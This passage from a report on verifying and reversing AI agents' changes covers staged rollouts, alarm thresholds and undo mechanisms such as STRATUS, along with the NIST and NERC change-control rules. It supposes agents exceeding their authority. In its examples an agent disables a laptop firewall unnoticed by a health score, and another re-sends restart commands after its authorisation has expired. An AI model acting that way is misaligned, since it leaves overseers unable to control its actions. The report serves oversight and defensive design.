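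| Changes to different settings conflict | Only with an added test | Testing shared conditions after every change |
| A defect appears under a foreseeable load | Only with an added test | Load tests with realistic traffic, hardware and spare capacity |
| A setting changed and then changed back between readings | No | A command log that the agent can't edit |
| Someone deleted the logs on the laptop | No | Copies of the logs on another server |
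| Someone copied data | No | Access logs, which may show that someone opened the file |
| A defect has a trigger that nobody foresaw | No | Monitoring, once the defect starts to cause trouble |
| The company asked for the wrong thing | No | Someone who understands the purpose of the change |

The added tests are most useful when the fault is present immediately and someone can define success. Repeating a scan takes little effort, and the test results raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on Chauhan's Terraform files from 34% to 92%. Load tests take much more, and are probably worth it for a gateway that serves hundreds of millions of people but not for one setting on a laptop.

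A company can learn from logs that the agent opened a folder to the network, but usually only after the folder is open. If the agent made the change through a tool that keeps no log, the company may have no evidence of it. Monitoring has a similar delay. Microsoft took three hours on 12 November to work out that it had too few working servers, and by then most of the damage to that day's email was under way.

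Three of the faults in the table remain even with all these additions. Testers can't check for a trigger they haven't thought of, and a test based on the company's stated purpose can't show that the purpose was mistaken. The third fault is copied data, because inspecting the laptop later can't establish where the data went. If the access log shows that the agent opened a payroll file it had no reason to read, the company should therefore treat the contents as exposed.

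## Acting on the result across many devices

A post-change check produces a separate result for each finance laptop, but the company has to make one decision about the whole job. It can let the agent continue, pause the agent, reverse the change or call in a person. In a staged rollout, the agent changes a small group of laptops first and moves on only if that group passes, so the company makes this decision while most laptops are still unchanged.

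Large software companies release their own products this way. The blog post *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) describes Amazon starting with one machine, then a small region, then larger ones, and taking most of a week to reach everywhere. Vercel, which hosts websites, releases to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage.

The SMBv1 job has only a four-hour window, but the first group's settings need to be read again after the next policy refresh, which may come eight hours after the change. The second group should therefore wait until the following evening, and the change record needs a separate time window for each group.

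### How large the first group should be

Applying a change to one group of laptops first protects the others only if the fault appears in that group. If the change would fail on a share p of devices, the chance that a random group of n devices contains at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of devices on which the change fails | Chance that a random 50 include a failure | Group needed for a 95% chance |
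|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 39.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 2,995 |

Fifty laptops are enough to catch a fault that affects one machine in ten, but they will usually miss one that affects one in a hundred. A change that breaks 5.8% of laptops, or 116 of the 2,000, still has a one in 20 chance of causing no failures in a group of 50.

The formula assumes a very large fleet. Among 2,000 laptops, a 1% failure rate means 20 failures, and a group of 277 has a 95% chance of including at least one. A 0.1% rate means two failures, and the agent would have to change about 1,550 laptops, most of the fleet, for the same chance. This matters little if the fault is minor, since a technician can repair two laptops by hand. If the fault would destroy someone's files, a staged rollout is the wrong protection, and the company needs backups before the agent starts.

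### Which devices it should contain

The figures above also assume that the company picks the group at random. It may prefer laptops at head office, where technicians can reach them quickly, but those may all be the same recent model. If the change breaks an old model and finance has 20 of them, a random group of 50 has about a 60% chance of including none, while a group from head office may have no chance of including one.

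The company should therefore sort the list by model, Windows version and anything else likely to affect the change, and take laptops from every type. One laptop is enough to expose a fault that affects every machine of its type. If a fault affects only one in ten, the company needs 29 laptops of that type for a 95% chance of including an affected one. Six models and three Windows versions make up to 18 types, and 29 of each would be 522 laptops, over a quarter of the fleet. A reasonable compromise is to put one or two of each type in the first group and many more in the second.

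Some faults appear only when two versions of a system work together. Azure Front Door, Microsoft's service for delivering web traffic, failed for eight and a half hours on 29 October 2025. According to paddo, two versions of its control system processed valid customer settings and produced output that triggered a dormant bug. Microsoft had a staged rollout and a saved configuration known to work, but no test that covered both versions at once.

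### How many failures should stop the rollout

Stopping at the first failure can halt a sound change, because some laptops fail for ordinary reasons, such as a flat battery during the restart. For a first group of 50 laptops, the next table compares a sound change that fails on 1% of laptops with a faulty one that fails on 10%.

| Rule | Chance of stopping the sound change | Chance of stopping the faulty change |
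|---|---|---|
| Stop at 1 failure | 39.5% | 99.5% |
| Stop at 2 failures | 8.9% | 96.6% |
| Stop at 3 failures | 1.4% | 88.8% |

Stopping at two failures is probably best here, because it stops far fewer sound changes than stopping at one and still catches nearly all the faulty ones. The right threshold also depends on the kind of failure. The company can tolerate one laptop that still has SMBv1 enabled, because that laptop is no worse off than before. But a single laptop that no longer starts, or whose firewall the agent turned off, is reason enough to pause at once.

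It also helps to watch some laptops that haven't had the change. If they lose their network connection as often that evening as the laptops that have, the change probably isn't the cause. paddo reports that Netflix statistically compares new and old versions of its software in this way.

The company should write these thresholds into the change record before the rollout, and software outside the agent should apply them.

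### How many alarms are real

A check that runs on every change will also raise false alarms, and over a year they may outnumber the real ones. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes and 2% go wrong. Suppose the check catches 95% of the bad changes and raises a false alarm on 1% of the good ones.

| | Alarm | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| 200 bad changes | 190 | 10 |
| 9,800 good changes | 98 | 9,702 |

Of the 288 alarms, 66% are real, and the check misses 10 bad changes. If the false-alarm rate is 5% rather than 1%, the check still catches 190 bad changes but raises 490 false alarms, so only 28% of its alarms are real. The share of real alarms also falls as agents improve. If only 0.2% of changes go wrong, a check with a 1% false-alarm rate raises 19 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so only 16% are real.

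At 20 minutes each, 680 alarms take technicians about 227 hours a year, 163 of them spent on changes that were fine. After a few weeks of this, technicians may well approve changes without looking, or switch the gate off. With the gate off, all 200 bad changes go through. If staff approve half of the alarms without reading them, 105 bad changes go through, including 10 that the check missed and 95 that it caught.

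A less sensitive check could then protect the company better. One that caught 80% of bad changes and raised false alarms on 0.2% of good ones would produce about 180 alarms a year, 89% of them real. If staff investigated every alarm, 40 bad changes would get through instead of 105.

Approval requests before a change create a similar burden. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) applied a set of approval rules to recorded runs of AI agents. The rules would have interrupted 1,209 harmless runs 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. They would also have stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks where the researchers could identify one, although 11 of those depended on treating web page visits as a possible way to leak data. A person who gets that many requests during harmless work could easily approve a harmful one out of habit.

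Repeating the reading before alerting anyone removes many false alarms. If the second reading were independent of the first, 490 false alarms would fall to about 25, and 190 real alarms would fall to about 181. Fewer false alarms would disappear if the two readings shared a cause of error.

Automatic reversal also reduces the burden, because nobody has to look at each alarm first. Stripe released new versions of its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases for failing checks. paddo points out that Stripe never said how many of those were false alarms. A needless rollback mostly means a delay for a software company, but on a finance laptop it would mean another restart and turn SMBv1 back on.

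### What to do with unknown verdicts

Suppose a company has decided to stop a rollout at two failures. In the first group of 50 laptops, 44 pass, one fails and five are unknown. If the company counts the unknowns as passes, the rollout continues, even though those five laptops may be broken. If it counts them as failures, the rollout stops, and so will every future rollout in which a few laptops are offline in people's bags.

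Suppose the command log shows that three of the five were off all evening. The company can replace them with three others of the same types. The other two went silent after receiving the change. The change may have broken them, so the company should count them as failures until somebody has read them. With the known failure, that makes three failures, so the rollout pauses.

A paused rollout needs a deadline, or it may sit unnoticed for weeks. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a proposed design for controlling agents, treats pausing, deferring, escalating to a person and rolling back as separate responses, and allows a deferred decision to become a rollback when time runs out. Rolling back is a poor default for laptops that aren't reporting, and it is better to call a person when the deadline passes. The rollback command may not reach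 the laptops either, and if only the reporting software has failed, the agent could undo a correct change without anyone being able to see the result.

### When automatic reversal is safe

Reversal is appealing because nobody has to find the cause of a fault first, but it is another change, with its own restart and ways to fail. The change record should therefore authorise it in advance, list the values to restore and allow enough time to restore them. The check should then read the laptop's configuration again after the reversal.

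Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly:

1. A full copy of the earlier state exists.
2. Whoever acts can write it back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The SMBv1 setting on one laptop can meet all three conditions. A folder that the agent opened to the office network fails the third if anyone copied its contents. Reversibility is hard to judge for a whole set of tools. Waghmare and Sufi provisionally rated 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115 in their least reversible class. Sufi then reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system, and only 75 matched the originals. He rated 67 of the others as harder to undo and six as easier.

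Even an exact restoration can erase changes that someone else has made in the meantime. In experiments with text files, Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had another writer add to it, and then restored the saved copy. This returned the file to its original state but deleted the other writer's work. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but when they overlapped, a person had to resolve the conflict. Similarly, deleting a table that the agent had created made a database look as it did before, but also erased a row that someone had added since.

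On the finance laptops, restoring everything from the 19:45 reading would erase a repair a technician made at 21:30. The agent's software should restore only the settings the agent changed, and only where they still have the values the agent gave them.

The earlier state may also have been worse. Restoring it on a finance laptop turns SMBv1 back on, and reversing a security patch brings back a flaw that attackers may already know about. The company should reverse a change only if the laptop is worse off with it.

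| Result on a finance laptop | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It can't open the test file, which it could at 19:45 | Reverse automatically, then check again | The earlier state worked, and the company has a copy |
| The client component is still on | Finish the change if the record allows it | Reversal would turn the server component back on too |
| The firewall is off, and the log shows that the agent did it | Turn it back on, pause the agent and call a person | The laptop is exposed, and the agent may do the same elsewhere |
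| The firewall is off, and the log has no such command | Call a person | A technician may have turned it off for a reason |
| Files are missing | Pause the agent and call a person | Only a backup can bring them back |

Safeguards against deletion need to be in place before the agent acts, as PocketOS learned when it lost its database. The agent's tool can move a file to a backup area instead of deleting it. For databases, paddo recommends adding the new structure and removing the old one only after both have worked for a while.

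Some actions can only be compensated for, not undone, such as a payment that the recipient has to return. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that automated compensation assumes that someone has written a procedure for it and that the earlier state can be rebuilt, but both assumptions may be false.

A reversal that nobody has tried is also unreliable. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that update themselves, recommends testing the rollback procedure and identifying the effects it can't reverse before the update goes live. As a test, the company could reverse the SMBv1 change on five laptops in the first group, read the setting back from each, and then apply the change again.

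### STRATUS and the undoing of failed repairs

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built automatic reversal into a group of AI agents that repair cloud applications. They require that a repair not leave the system worse than before.

1. One agent detects a fault and another diagnoses it. Neither may change anything.
2. A third agent plans a repair. STRATUS saves the current state and lets no other agent make changes in the meantime.
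3. The repair agent runs at most 20 commands.
4. STRATUS calculates a severity score, which is a weighted sum of the active alerts, the breaches of service agreements and the unhealthy machines.
5. If the score is the same or lower, the repair stays. If it is higher, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last.
6. If the fault remains, the repair agent can try another plan, up to a limit of nine retries.

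In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a faulty version of an application, and the score rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30. STRATUS undoes the commands, which returns the score to 15. In another, the score rises from 12 to 18 while the agent moves work off a machine, then falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. A check after every command would have stopped that repair halfway.

Chen and colleagues prove that the score after each attempt never exceeds the score at the start. The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that every undo is exact. To support the second assumption, STRATUS refuses commands it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can. The researchers concede that perfect undo is still difficult in practice, for example when a command affects an outside system.

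The proof also doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. Customers would experience the system at a score of 30 before STRATUS returned it to 15. The score measures the system's health, so an agent could turn off a firewall without authorisation and leave the score unchanged. A company would still need to compare the settings with a change record.

The researchers tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, the benchmark also used to test RIVA, and compared it with two reduced versions.

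| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 9 of 13 (69.2%) |
| Several attempts, without undoing failed ones | 3 of 13 (23.1%) |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) |

The best competing agent solved 46.2%. Retrying without undoing failed repairs helped very little, presumably because each one made the problem harder for the next attempt. Thirteen problems are a small sample, but six extra successes are hard to attribute to chance alone.

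On ITBench, a similar benchmark, STRATUS solved 50% of the problems (nine of 18), while the benchmark's own agent solved 9.2%. This result is weaker than it looks because in eight of the problems, the fault disappeared once STRATUS restarted the affected parts of the application, which wouldn't work for a lasting fault such as a wrong setting.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes several of STRATUS's creators, tested STRATUS on 90 problems with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper also tested Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the same model. Half of the tests included noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault.

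| Share of faults repaired | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Claude Code | 75.6% | 76.3% |

Clark and colleagues credit undo-and-retry for STRATUS's 78.5%, the highest score in the study. But Claude Code scored close to STRATUS without noise and much higher than STRATUS with it. On 13 problems of new kinds, such as disk errors and self-sustaining overloads, STRATUS repaired 59.0% without noise and 30.8% with it. Clark and colleagues observed that agents pursue the first plausible anomaly they find, which may be noise. Noise could also raise the severity score just after a good repair and cause STRATUS to undo it, although the study didn't test this.

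The number of attempts may help flag a wrong diagnosis. Without noise, STRATUS averaged 1.88 attempts when its diagnosis was right and 3.82 when it was wrong. Even with a wrong diagnosis, it repaired the fault 61.5% of the time, so a successful repair doesn't show that the diagnosis was right. A company could limit an agent to two attempts on a live system and then bring in a person.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from test systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research in the field, finds the same of the evidence for reliability practices in agent applications, including the ability to roll back an agent's actions.

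### Repeating unfinished work after a connection returns

Suppose the agent's authorisation ends at midnight. It loses its connection at 22:50, just after sending restart commands to 300 finance laptops, and reconnects at 00:20. Its notes list all 300 restarts as unfinished. If it sends the commands again, it will be acting without authorisation and may restart laptops that already restarted an hour and a half earlier.

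According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt never happened, if repeating the action does no further harm, or if the receiving system discards duplicates. The agent in this example meets none of these conditions unless each command carried a unique key, as in Li's experiments.

Restoring the agent itself creates a similar danger. If it crashes and restarts from a copy saved at 22:00, it has no record of what it did after that and may repeat it. It may also use an approval that someone withdrew at 22:30. The same paper describes ACRFence, a prototype that logs irreversible actions separately and checks the log when an agent is restored.

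Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* describes a hypothetical hospital whose purchasing agent loses its connection before a supplier's confirmation arrives. Ordering again could bring a second shipment, while stopping all orders could delay supplies that patients need. Someone has to compare the order number with the supplier's records and check that the original approval is still valid.

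After the Microsoft 365 outage in November, the city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online counters closed through the weekend and reopened them one at a time after checks, even though Microsoft was already restoring its services. The finance job could resume in the same cautious way:

1. Software outside the agent holds back every queued command.
2. It confirms that the change record is still in force and that nobody has withdrawn the approval.
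3. It reads each laptop's settings and the time of its last restart.
4. The agent finishes only what is missing, using the original keys.

At 00:20 the job would stop at the second step, and the remaining laptops would need a new record. The check can still read those laptops because reading doesn't change anything on them.

Staff also need a way to stop the agent during an outage. If the agent, the stop button and the backup system all depend on the same sign-in service, one failure can disable all three.

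### What to keep and what the rules require

Months later, an auditor or an engineer looking for a latent defect may need to reconstruct the whole job, and the final readings aren't enough to do that.

| Evidence to keep | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| The change record, with who approved it and when | What the company authorised |
| The readings from before and after, with their times and sources | What changed on each laptop |
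| The agent's full command log, including failed attempts | What the agent tried to do |
| The version of the check, with the fields it ignored | Which faults the check could have detected |
| Every verdict, including unknowns and results that later ones replaced | What staff had in front of them when they decided |
| Each decision to continue, pause, reverse or overrule, with a name and a reason | Who accepted the risk |

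Two sets of rules already require part of this. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) is a catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies use. Its control CM-4, as reproduced in NIST Mapper's *Impact Analyses (CM-4)*, requires an organisation to analyse the security and privacy effects of a change before making it.

CM-4(2), an addition to CM-4, requires the organisation to verify after a change that the affected safeguards are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome", according to the text in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*. For the finance laptops, reading back a setting isn't enough, because a laptop with the client component still on doesn't produce the desired outcome. But CM-4(2) applies to the safeguards that a change affects, so it doesn't clearly require a search for unrelated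 changes. It is in NIST's standard sets of controls for moderate-impact and high-impact systems, while CM-4 itself is also in the low-impact set. NIST's August 2025 update didn't change CM-4.

Electric utilities in North America have stricter rules, set by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). In March 2026, the US energy regulator, FERC, approved a new version of NERC's rules on configuration changes (*Virtualization Reliability Standards*, 2026). The new version takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the rules. Utilities may adopt it earlier.

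NERC's *CIP-010-5* sets these requirements for computer systems that could affect the grid:

- A utility must authorise any change that alters how certain security controls behave.
- It must then verify that the change did not harm those controls. Acceptable evidence includes automated verification, or records showing that the controls still work, that staff corrected them, or that they reversed the change.
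- On high-impact systems, it must test the change beforehand and document how the test environment differs from the live one.
- On high-impact systems, it must also look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days and investigate any it finds.
- It must keep the evidence for three calendar years.

The 35-day interval is long for systems that agents can change in seconds. With checks that far apart, an unauthorised change made at a random moment would go unseen for 17.5 days on average. The monitoring rule also exempts systems that are technically incapable of being monitored. FERC was concerned that utilities could decide for themselves which systems qualified without telling anyone, so it ordered NERC to set criteria and require reports.

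Neither CM-4 nor the change requirements in CIP-010-5 mention AI agents. Both apply to changes regardless of who or what makes them, so a utility can't avoid verification by giving the work to an agent. CIP-010-5 accepts, as evidence of authorisation, change records that authorise systems to automate changes, and an AI agent would probably count as such a system. The wording suits a script, whose possible actions someone can list in advance, but the standard doesn't specify how narrowly the record must limit what the automation may do. A utility could arguably authorise an agent to "maintain security settings" in a single line, and would then have almost nothing specific to compare the agent's changes with.
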